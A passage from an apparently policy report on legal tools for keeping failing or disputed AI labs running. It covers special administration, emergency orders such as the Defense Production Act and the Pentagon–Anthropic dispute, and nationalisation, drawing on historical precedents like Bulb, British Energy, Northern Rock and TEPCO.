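Falling energy prices explain most of the improvement. The government had bought energy for £1.63 billion, but Octopus had agreed to repay it at the official price cap, which turned out to be much higher. The BBC's *Octopus to repay £3bn to taxpayers for Bulb rescue* puts the resulting gain at £1.28 billion. Octopus made its last payment in September 2024. Octopus Energy's *UK Government reaps £1.5bn profit from Octopus-Bulb deal, closing the bailout chapter* (2024) presents the result as a £1.5 billion profit for the government, but this seems to leave out the cost of running Bulb before the sale. Overall, the rescue roughly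 broke even, with a good deal of luck.

### Thames Water

Thames Water serves about 16 million people in and around London and owes more than £20 billion. No water company has ever gone into special administration, though Thames has been close for several years. In 2025 a judge approved a £3 billion loan weeks before the company would have run out of money. That August the government lined up FTI Consulting, a professional services firm, to act as administrator if necessary.

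Supporters of special administration for Thames Water favour it mainly because it could reduce the company's debt. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP quoted in The Independent's *Government lines up insolvency firm in case of Thames Water collapse*, argued that reducing the debt would free money for cleaning up sewage. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, went further and called nationalisation the best solution.

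By August, however, Burnham had reportedly put the idea of special administration on hold. Thames needed about £2 billion to keep operating until the end of 2027, and taxpayers might have had to provide it with no certainty of finding a buyer. Eastern Eye's *Andy Burnham wanted to seize Thames Water* also reports worries that the government could lose in court. It would have to show that Thames was insolvent or had broken its obligations so badly that it should not keep its licence. Insolvency is hard to prove while creditors keep lending, and they have since agreed to provide another £2.4 billion, enough to last until autumn 2027.

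The creditors have good reason to pay, because they have taken effective control of Thames and could lose that control and much of their money in special administration. Their rescue plan would write off £4 billion of loans, but it depends on Ofwat sparing the company from pollution fines for several years, according to UA.News' *Thames Water asks creditors for another £2.4bn*. In July they considered offering the government a "golden share", which would let it veto certain decisions. A source close to them said they might go to court if the state took over, according to Reuters' *Thames Water creditors propose 'golden share' to avoid nationalization* (2026).

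In late November 2026 Thames asked the High Court to let creditors vote on postponing some debts from March 2027 to March 2028. Its lawyers said the company would "most likely" enter special administration if the postponement failed, according to Parke's *Thames Water warns High Court it will 'most likely' plunge into administration*. Thames planned the vote for 17 December and a further hearing for 13 January. Ofwat did not object to the postponement but made clear it was not endorsing the wider rescue.

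Thames shows that special administration can put pressure on creditors even when no one uses it, and that a company can stay in trouble for a long time when neither side wants to act first. Like the European test for failing banks, the water rules can also apply to a solvent company that has seriously breached its duties. A similar rule for AI would first have to set clear duties for labs.

### Why the government kept British Energy out of administration

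British Energy ran eight nuclear power stations, which produced about a fifth of the electricity used in England and Wales and half of Scotland's. Electricity prices fell, one station closed unexpectedly, and by the end of August 2002 the company had £78 million in cash, probably too little for September's bills. It also had £610 million of unused bank credit, but the directors thought it might be illegal to borrow this money when they could not be sure of repaying it. They asked the government for help, and on 9 September it offered a loan of up to £410 million.

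Nuclear operators had no special administration regime, so the alternative was ordinary administration. The National Audit Office's *The restructuring of British Energy* (2006) explains why officials thought this was too risky. A reactor needs constant control and cooling while it contains fuel, even after it shuts down. Britain had limited capacity to receive and store spent fuel, so some reactors would have had to stay fuelled for many years.

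The nuclear inspectors had already pointed out that the company would keep its nuclear licence in administration, but the administrator's duty would be to creditors, with no overriding duty to protect health and safety. The inspectors could have ordered improvements, but the company had no money to make them. They also worried that skilled staff would leave. If nobody bought the stations, a liquidator could have disclaimed them, which means giving them up because they cost more than they were worth. The stations and their clean-up costs would then have passed to the state.

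Closing the stations suddenly would have caused power cuts too. The grid operator warned that by January 2003, demand would exceed supply by 20% without the stations in England and Wales. Officials expected that they would have to cut off most customers in turn, for three hours at a time.

Advisers estimated that restructuring the company would cost taxpayers £1.4 billion to £2.5 billion, and that administration would cost £1.2 billion to £2.5 billion. The estimates were too close to decide the matter, and the government chose restructuring because its other risks seemed smaller, but it kept preparing for a planned administration in case the negotiations failed.

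British Energy repaid the loan in December 2003 by selling its American and Canadian businesses, and the restructuring took effect in January 2005. Creditors exchanged what they were owed for new bonds and 97.5% of the shares. Existing shareholders lost 87% of their money. The state took on the cost of existing contracts for spent fuel and guaranteed the Nuclear Liabilities Fund, which pays for decommissioning. In return, the company agreed to pay 65% of its spare cash into the fund each year.

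The price of electricity then rose from £12 per megawatt hour in September 2002 to more than £50 in early 2006, while officials had tested the plan only at prices between £15 and £21. The Public Accounts Committee's *Forty-Third Report* pointed out that they had not considered how the plan would divide the gains if prices were high. By February 2006, creditors who had lent £834 million held bonds and shares worth £3.9 billion. The public also gained, through the cash payments, but it was responsible for £5.3 billion of nuclear liabilities. The French company EDF bought British Energy for £12.5 billion in 2009.

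An AI lab has no close equivalent to the physical danger of a reactor, because a model needs no cooling once it is switched off. But the inspectors' other concerns apply almost unchanged. A lab in administration would still need money for security and people who understood its systems, and its administrator would put creditors first.

### What a regime for AI labs would need

An AI law would have to say which services are essential. In the British regimes, a company's licence or legal status mostly settles this, but American labs do not need a licence. Bulb's case suggests a workable test. Any one of its customers could have switched supplier easily, but Bulb needed special treatment because nobody could take all of them at once. An AI service could count as essential if its users could not move to another provider before the interruption caused serious harm. That would depend on rivals'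 spare computing power and on what the users did with the service.

The law should also cover every subsidiary that holds the weights, employs key staff or rents the computers. The water regime does not cover other companies in a group that raise money, according to Latham & Watkins' *Pouring Oil on Troubled Waters*. An AI regime with the same gap might give an administrator control of the company that serves customers but not the one that owns the model.

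A duty to keep services running could make an unsafe model harder to withdraw. Suppose the example lab already sells a model that brings in $400 million a month after running costs, and tests show that it helps criminals break into hospital computers. Withdrawing the model would increase the cash the lab uses up each month from $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion. An administrator who took over with the $4.5 billion reserve would then run out of money after about ten weeks and need a $1.2 billion loan to complete a three-month sale.

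| | Paid per dollar of unsecured debt |
|---|---|
| Keep selling the model | 60 cents |
| Withdraw it | 54 cents |
| Withdraw it, and the lab sells for $3 billion less | 39 cents |
| Break the lab up at once | 32.5 cents |

Withdrawing the model is affordable, but an administrator who owed duties only to customers and creditors might hesitate. The law should put public safety first, continuity second and creditors third. It should also let the administrator move customers to an older, safer model where one exists. To stop an official from using safety as a pretext, the law could require a written finding from independent testers and a court hearing within a few days of any emergency withdrawal.

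Neither insolvency practitioners nor most judges could assess such a finding alone. The court could appoint an experienced AI engineer as joint administrator and have its own technical adviser with no financial interest in the lab or its rivals. Both should be on call before a failure. Ofgem hired its insolvency advisers in 2019, two years before it needed them for Bulb. This expertise would cost little compared with the lab's other spending. Teneo's fees for the first 14 months came to £35.4 million, roughly what the example lab spends in a day.

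Delay would cost much more. If the example lab's administration lasted 13 months, as Bulb's did before the sale, and the administrator cut spending to $1 billion a month by stopping training, the lab would need to borrow $8.5 billion on top of its reserve. Even if the lab sold for $22 billion, unsecured creditors would receive only 17.5 cents on the dollar after it repaid that loan. On these figures, creditors would do better from a sale than from an immediate break-up only if the sale took less than ten months, and a lab that had trained nothing new for that long would probably sell for less than $22 billion. The law could limit administration to six months and let a court extend it for particular services that users still could not replace.

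### Whether a guarantee of continuity encourages reckless borrowing

Lenders might be less careful if they knew the government would keep a lab running. British Energy's creditors ended up with more than four times what they had lent, and Railtrack's shareholders recovered most of the last market price of their shares. But keeping the service going didn't require either payout. The government agreed to a restructuring that left British Energy's creditors owning the company, and it helped pay for Railtrack's quick exit from administration.

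Special administration can be hard on lenders. Thames Water's creditors have offered to write off £4 billion and lend £2.4 billion more to try to avoid it, which suggests they don't expect it to bail them out. At the example lab, unsecured creditors would do worse in a 13-month administration than in a break-up. Special administration generally doesn't promise, as bank resolution often does, that no creditor will end up worse off than in a liquidation.

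The threat of losses is not enough, since Thames built up its debts while the regime already existed. Lenders may have doubted that any government would use it. Rules that apply before a failure are more dependable. Ofgem used to let new energy suppliers into the market with few checks, and the National Audit Office found that this had increased the risk and cost of their failing. Ofgem now requires suppliers to hold a minimum amount of capital. Its *Supplier Financial Resilience Report 2026* (2026) says that the industry overall stayed well above the minimum in 2025–26, although a price shock like that of 2021 would be a better test.

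A similar rule could stop a lab from taking on new debt unless it kept three months' spending in reserve, which would be $4.5 billion for the example lab. A lab that fell short could still sell shares to raise money it would not have to repay.

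## Emergency orders to a company that stays in private hands

An emergency order leaves a company's managers in place, unlike special administration, which puts new people in charge, usually because the company is short of money. A government can use an emergency order even on a solvent company. In the United States, the president needs legal authority to give an emergency order, and the leading case on the limits of that authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

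### What Truman could not do

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike over pay. President Harry Truman feared that a strike would interrupt the supply of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies still owned the mills, and their presidents kept running them under government instructions. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

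Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the president's power to act must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither allowed Truman to seize the mills. Some statutes did let the government take property, but he had not met their conditions. In 1947, Congress had considered a power to seize plants in labour disputes and rejected it. The mills went back to their owners, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

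Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions by what Congress has done about them. A president who acts with Congress's authorisation has the most power. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where whether the president has the power may depend on events. A president who acts against the will of Congress has the least power, and can rely only on powers the Constitution gives the president alone. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category.

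Congress has passed no law on seizing AI labs. If a president seized one without relying on a statute, the legal authority to do so might be uncertain, or the courts might rule against the seizure, as they did when Truman seized the steel mills in 1952. Using an existing statute would be much safer.

### The Defense Production Act, power by power

The broadest candidate is the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the act contains several quite different powers, some in constant use and others hardly tested.

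| Power | What the government can require | A possible use at an AI lab | How well established it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | The company fills the government's order before anyone else's | Government requests to a model go to the front of the queue | Routine, including for software |
| Compelled contracts | The company accepts and performs a contract | The lab serves a customer it has turned down | Largely untested |
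| Allocation | The company distributes goods, services or facilities as the president directs | The lab reserves computing power for hospitals | Barely used since the Korean War |
| Information gathering | The company reports on its business | The lab reports training runs, safety tests and its model weights | The Biden administration used it for AI in an order since rescinded |

The president can use the first three powers when they are "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", which is a loose test. A company that disobeys can face criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects a lab to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days to get.

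How far the government could go depends on whether it wants an existing product on new terms or a new product. If it demanded a model that a lab already sells, but without the lab's contractual ban on certain uses, it could argue that the weights are identical and only the terms have changed. The allocation power lets the president set "conditions", which supports this argument. The lab would reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks that neither side has an easy case but that the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

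An order to retrain the model so that it no longer refused certain tasks would be harder to defend, because the result looks much more like a new product. Some agencies believe they can make companies accept orders for things the companies don't normally supply. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have had to grant this power clearly, and did not. The Act's regulations let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts accept that a lab's choices in training a model are expression.

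The Act is better suited to making companies supply things than to stopping them from doing something. At the example lab, officials could probably use a priority order to keep a hospital's software running ahead of other work, but they would have more trouble using the Act to prevent the release of the unsafe model. A priority order is also still a purchase, which the customer has to pay for. It would not rescue a lab that had no money for its computing bills.

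Most of these powers will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them again. They were due to lapse on 30 September, but a stopgap spending law that President Trump signed at the start of that month extended authorities for "defense production", as The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* reported. The new date comes from a clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

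The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would renew the Act for longer, until 2031, but let the president use priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This condition is less restrictive than it appears, because the president declares national emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by August.

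### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the government threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it did not think Claude was safe for either purpose. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

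On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to provide Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from defence work or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Rozenshtein pointed out the next day that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was indispensable.

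Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company. The government never used the Defense Production Act. Instead, on 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

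The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws that different courts review, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March. The California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

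In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair hearing. The government's entire official justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures had been taken. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Its remaining reason was that officials did not trust a company that had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. But Lin rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

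The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It was applying a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, whereas the law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it, whatever the motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also found that the Pentagon had acted over the contract and not to punish Anthropic for its public statements, which it had tolerated for years. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive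 conduct, as the words around it do.

The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but this ruling does not bar other agencies from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

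### The order to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5

While these cases were under way, the Commerce Department intervened over a genuine safety question. On 12 June 2026 it directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 days before officials learned of a way round its safeguards. Insurance Journal called the order the most significant government incursion into an AI company's operations so far. An executive order earlier that month had said the United States was not creating a licensing system for AI models.

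An analyst quoted by Insurance Journal described the directive as a use of export controls. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which may be why the order depended on users' nationality rather than their location. To comply, a lab that does not know its customers' nationalities has to check them all or block everyone. The order would also have done little to stop an American who used the same trick.

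Anthropic warned that the same standard could halt every lab's new models. Its senior staff negotiated with officials including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the restriction was temporary. The episode showed that the government can restrict a model within days without changing who owns the company. A long restriction could still endanger the company. If losing its foreign users cost the example lab $400 million a month, a three-month sale would require $5.7 billion instead of $4.5 billion. The last safe date for a takeover would then be less than eight weeks away instead of three months.

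### Control without ownership in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain went further in April 2025, when British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was preparing to close the country's last two working blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe. Jingye said it was losing about £700,000 a day and had stopped buying enough raw materials. A blast furnace that cools may never restart, so the government had only weeks to act. It recalled Parliament on Saturday, 12 April, and the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act became law that day.

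The Act lets a minister direct a steel company to keep using particular assets if they are at risk of closing and keeping them running is in the public interest. Failing to comply is a crime, and officials can then enter the site, by force if necessary, and run the assets themselves. Jingye kept its shares, but officials took charge of day-to-day decisions, and by the autumn the state had spent more than £200 million on coal, iron ore and wages. Ministers rejected the opposition's request for an expiry date and acknowledged from the start that public ownership was the likely next step.

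Nexperia, a Nijmegen-based maker of simple but widely used chips, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law on the availability of goods, which no minister had used before. He feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production abroad. The order let him block or reverse decisions about the company's assets, staff and intellectual property for up to a year, while normal production continued. Separately, a court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang at the request of other Nexperia executives and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

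China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which packaged most of its chips. Carmakers in several countries ran short of chips, and Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary stopped taking instructions from head office. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after talks with China. The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company.

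The British state controlled everything it needed at a single site, but the Dutch minister could not enforce the order to Nexperia abroad. An AI lab that keeps copies of its weights in foreign data centres is more like Nexperia. A government that ordered the lab to switch off a model would need the cooperation of whoever controlled those computers, and a hostile foreign government could refuse.

### Whether these powers punish caution

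A government that can give a lab orders in an emergency can also use that power against a lab whose safety limits it dislikes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is good evidence for this worry. Anthropic openly stated two limits and said it would help its customer leave, but it was still labeled a supply chain risk, a designation designed for saboteurs. The result is troubling even if the D.C. Circuit is right that nobody was retaliating, because a company can become a supply chain risk just by building a refusal into its model. National Law Review notes that the same reasoning could cover a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay.

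Supporters of the Pentagon answer that it cannot depend on a supplier that reserves the right to decide which lawful operations its product will support, as Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It does not justify Hegseth's original announcement, which barred defence contractors from using Claude even in work unrelated to the military.

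Anthropic could afford to litigate, and the D.C. Circuit noted that its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the ban. A weaker lab might have run out of money. The example lab has six months of cash, and Lin's final ruling came exactly six months after Trump's announcement. Lin's temporary order came within four weeks, which would have been soon enough, but the Washington case took more than six months even on an accelerated timetable.

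Faster review is therefore the most useful safeguard. A 30-day limit on emergency orders would work best if only a judge could extend it, since the government would then have to go to court. The Dutch order had a one-year limit, which is too long for a company that could fail in six months. Officials should also have to publish their reasons when they issue the order, leaving out any details that would help an attacker and giving those only to the judge. The memorandum in the Anthropic case would have looked much weaker if the Pentagon had needed to produce it on 27 February.

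Procedural requirements alone may not be enough. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's petition, the D.C. Circuit excused the Pentagon's failure to give notice because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. A statute could prevent courts from excusing such failures by making an order void if officials skip the required steps. Congress could also provide that a limit written openly into a contract is not, by itself, a supply chain risk, while hidden functions would still count as one. Some companies would no doubt describe ordinary commercial restrictions as safety measures, but the government could refuse to buy from them.

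Another safeguard is to separate the customer from the regulator. The Pentagon was a dissatisfied customer of Anthropic and also decided whether the company was dangerous. A department should be able to end its own contracts, but any wider restriction should require a finding about the product from an agency that is not buying it. Only a judge would be fully separate. The Commerce Department came closer to this role in June, but it answers to the same president, whose government was then fighting Anthropic in two courts.

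None of this helps if a company gives in to a threat, because there is then no order for a judge to review. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change a company's behaviour, and other leading labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Congress could at least require officials to report any demand they back with emergency powers, including demands that companies accept.

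## Nationalisation: legal routes, compensation and exit

An emergency order leaves a company with its existing owners and eventually expires. A government that wants lasting control, or that has to spend heavily to keep a company running, may take ownership instead. If the owners agree, existing law often gives officials the authority they need. If the owners refuse, a president needs a statute that authorises the takeover, as Truman's defeat over the steel mills showed. Congress has not passed one for AI labs.

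### How a state becomes an owner

| Route | Legal basis | What the government controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of shares by law | A statute, usually with rules on compensation | The whole company, including its debts | Northern Rock, 2008 |
| Purchase of assets | A contract, or a sale that a bankruptcy court approves | Whatever it buys, while most debts stay behind | General Motors, 2009 |
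| New shares for rescue money | The company's agreement, and a law that lets the government spend the money | Votes in proportion to its shares | Uniper, 2022 |
| Conservatorship | A statute for that industry | The powers of the board and shareholders | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Minority stake | The company's agreement, often linked to a grant | Some votes, and perhaps a board seat | Intel, 2025 |
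| Golden share | An agreement, often a condition of approving a merger | A veto over listed decisions | U.S. Steel, 2025 |

Whether the government buys a company's shares or its assets largely determines who bears the company's losses. Suppose the government took over the example lab's shares after its cash had run out. It would pay the shareholders nothing, but it would then own a business worth $22 billion that owed $30 billion. If it instead bought the business from the bankrupt company for $22 billion, creditors would bear the $8 billion shortfall. The US Treasury used the second method for General Motors. A new company, financed mainly by the Treasury, bought the carmaker's better factories and brands within six weeks of its bankruptcy filing, and the Treasury received about 61% of the new company's shares. A lab with three months of cash could wait six weeks for such a sale.

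Minority stakes are easier to arrange. Almost no federal statute expressly lets an agency take shares in return for a grant or a permit, but Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains how the Trump administration has relied on broad wording in several laws. The CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, lets the Commerce Department give "financial assistance", and the department used that money to acquire 9.9% of Intel. In return, Intel received its payments sooner and was freed from many of its grant obligations. The Pentagon appears to have used a part of the Defense Production Act that lets it fund expanded production for its planned 15% stake in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company.

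The U.S. government obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel through its power to review foreign takeovers for security risks. It let a Japanese company buy the steelmaker in return for a say over matters such as moving the company abroad or cutting planned investment. A similar share in an AI lab could carry a veto over selling the model weights or moving them overseas. It would cost the public almost nothing, but it could only block decisions, so it couldn't make a lab that was short of money pay its security staff.

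These deals may not all be lawful. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 lets an agency acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it, which could be an obstacle to buying a controlling stake. The Supreme Court has also held that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. But a company that agreed to a deal is unlikely to challenge it, even if it agreed under pressure. By late 2026 the government had stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

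### Northern Rock and the price of a rescued company

Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender that relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets. When those markets froze in 2007, it needed emergency loans from the Bank of England, and news of this led depositors to queue outside its branches. The government failed to find an acceptable private buyer, and in February 2008 Parliament passed the Banking (Special Provisions) Act, which let the Treasury take all the shares.

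An independent valuer, Andrew Caldwell, decided what the shareholders should receive. The Act required him to assume that the state had withdrawn all its financial support and would provide no more. A separate order also required him to assume that the bank could not continue as a going concern and was in administration. On these assumptions, he valued the shares, which had last traded at 90p, at zero.

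The shareholders argued that the bank still had considerable assets and that the rules were bound to produce a value at or near zero. They relied on the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires a fair balance between owners and the public interest, as Head of Legal's *The Northern Rock case in the Court of Appeal* (2009) explains. They lost in the High Court in February 2009 and in the Court of Appeal that July. According to Maitland Chambers' *SRM Global Master Fund LP v Treasury Commisioners (2009)* (2009), the appeal judges would have intervened only if the government's view of the public interest was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". The judges accepted that the aim was to put shareholders where they would have been if the Bank of England had never lent the money. Some shareholders also challenged Caldwell in a tribunal (*Northern Rock Applicants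 v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury*), but they never received a payment.

In July 2012 the European Court of Human Rights declared the last complaint inadmissible in *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom*. Its main reason, quoted in City AM's *Northern Rock shareholders lose legal fight*, was that letting the shareholders profit from value that only state support had preserved would have given the managers and owners of other banks a reason to seek similar support. *Right Property and Bank Nationalizations*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, criticises the court for deferring completely to the government and for treating individuals with savings at stake in the same way as hedge funds.

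The assumption of no public support is reasonable, since otherwise taxpayers would pay shareholders for value created by the taxpayers' own loans. The assumption that Northern Rock was already in administration is harder to defend, because it decided in advance whether the bank was insolvent or only short of cash, which was the question the shareholders most wanted to argue.

The same dispute could arise over the example lab today. Its shareholders could argue that the lab has $9 billion in cash and a business worth $22 billion, which leaves them $1 billion after $30 billion of debt. The government could reply that a sale would take three months and use up $4.5 billion of the cash, leaving shareholders nothing. A law for AI labs could exclude the value of public support from the valuation but let the valuer decide whether the lab would have survived without that support.

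### What American owners could claim

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts normally interpret this as fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. They measure the owner's loss, regardless of what the property is worth to the government. Compensation for a financially healthy AI lab would be very expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year.

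A failing lab would be much cheaper to nationalise. American law contains a principle similar to the one in Northern Rock. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the government took part of a ranch whose owners had permits to graze cattle on neighbouring federal land. The permits made the ranch more valuable, but the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for value it had created and could withdraw. The same argument might apply to a lab that depended on public loans or government contracts.

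An order to destroy property for safety reasons may require no compensation. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease fatal to nearby apple trees. The Supreme Court ruled that the state did not owe them the value of the cedars. By that reasoning, ordering the example lab to delete its unsafe model might cost the government nothing, whereas taking the model for its own use could cost the $2 billion that a bidder would have paid. No court has applied either case to a model, and the lab would no doubt dispute that its model is dangerous.

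The most relevant modern case is AIG, a huge insurer that nearly collapsed in September 2008. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered to lend it up to $85 billion in return for a 79.9% stake, and AIG's board accepted because the alternative was bankruptcy. Starr International, then AIG's largest shareholder, sued the government for tens of billions of dollars, claiming it had taken shareholders' property without compensation.

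In *Starr v. United States*, a trial judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand shares in AIG in return for a loan. But the judge awarded Starr, an AIG shareholder, nothing, because AIG's shares would have been worthless without the rescue. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the finding that the government's stake was illegal, but didn't decide whether the stake was legal. It held that any claim belonged to AIG, which had issued the new shares to the government. AIG's board had decided not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

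Shares that a government takes in exchange for rescuing a company are hard to challenge. The company has agreed to the deal, its shareholders may not be able to sue on its behalf, and they would struggle to prove a loss even if they could. This protects taxpayers from paying for a failed company twice. But a government that had helped cause a lab's cash crisis could also demand most of the lab's shares and perhaps never have to defend the deal in court.

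### Tokyo Electric Power and the cost of an accident

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. Under Japanese law, the operator of a nuclear plant has to pay for all the damage from an accident, with no upper limit, whether or not it was at fault. The law makes an exception for extraordinarily severe natural disasters, but the government refused to apply it.

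TEPCO could not pay the compensation it owed, and ordinary bankruptcy would have been bad for the victims because the holders of its bonds, worth about ¥5 trillion, ranked ahead of them by law. Bankruptcy might also have disrupted the electricity supply and the work at the damaged reactors. The government instead created a public fund to give TEPCO money for compensation. TEPCO and the other nuclear companies had to repay this money through annual contributions. In July 2012 the fund also bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares, which gave it just over half the votes and the option of converting some shares to get more than two-thirds.

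TEPCO stayed listed on the stock exchange, and its existing shareholders kept a smaller stake. Critics objected that the rescue protected shareholders and lenders while electricity customers paid much of the cost. By 2023 the official estimate for compensation, decontamination and decommissioning had reached ¥23.4 trillion, more than 20 times what the state had paid for its stake in the company.

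Because TEPCO survived, victims had a company to sue and the plant kept workers who knew it. If an AI lab's model caused a disaster, a government that bought only the lab's useful assets would leave victims with claims against a company that could not pay them. If it took over the whole company, it would have to decide whether to pay them in full. Japan had settled that question long before the accident by making nuclear operators liable without limit. An AI law could at least rank victims ahead of lenders. A similar rule in Japan would have removed one of the main arguments for rescuing TEPCO's shareholders.

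### From a backstop to a stake

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, was the first American bill to mention nationalising AI, though only as a subject for study. It would require developers of the largest models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing, and to hand over the weights if the department asked. The department would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Congress would have to pass another law before the department could use any of those options.

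A few weeks later, in November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a government "backstop", or guarantee, could help to finance the company's computing infrastructure. A guarantee would have let OpenAI borrow more cheaply because taxpayers would have repaid lenders if it defaulted. After an outcry, Friar said that OpenAI was not seeking one. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that made bad decisions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout because if one lab failed, others would take its place.

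By 2026 the discussion had moved from guarantees to shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Altman had privately suggested a government stake to officials. On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in the leading labs and make the public a partner in "this revolution". Sacks, who had left the White House by then, warned that nationalisation could lead to a Chinese-style system of social control.

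Reports in early July said that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House. In a later interview with *TIME*, Trump firmly rejected nationalising the labs, according to TGcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. But when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might".

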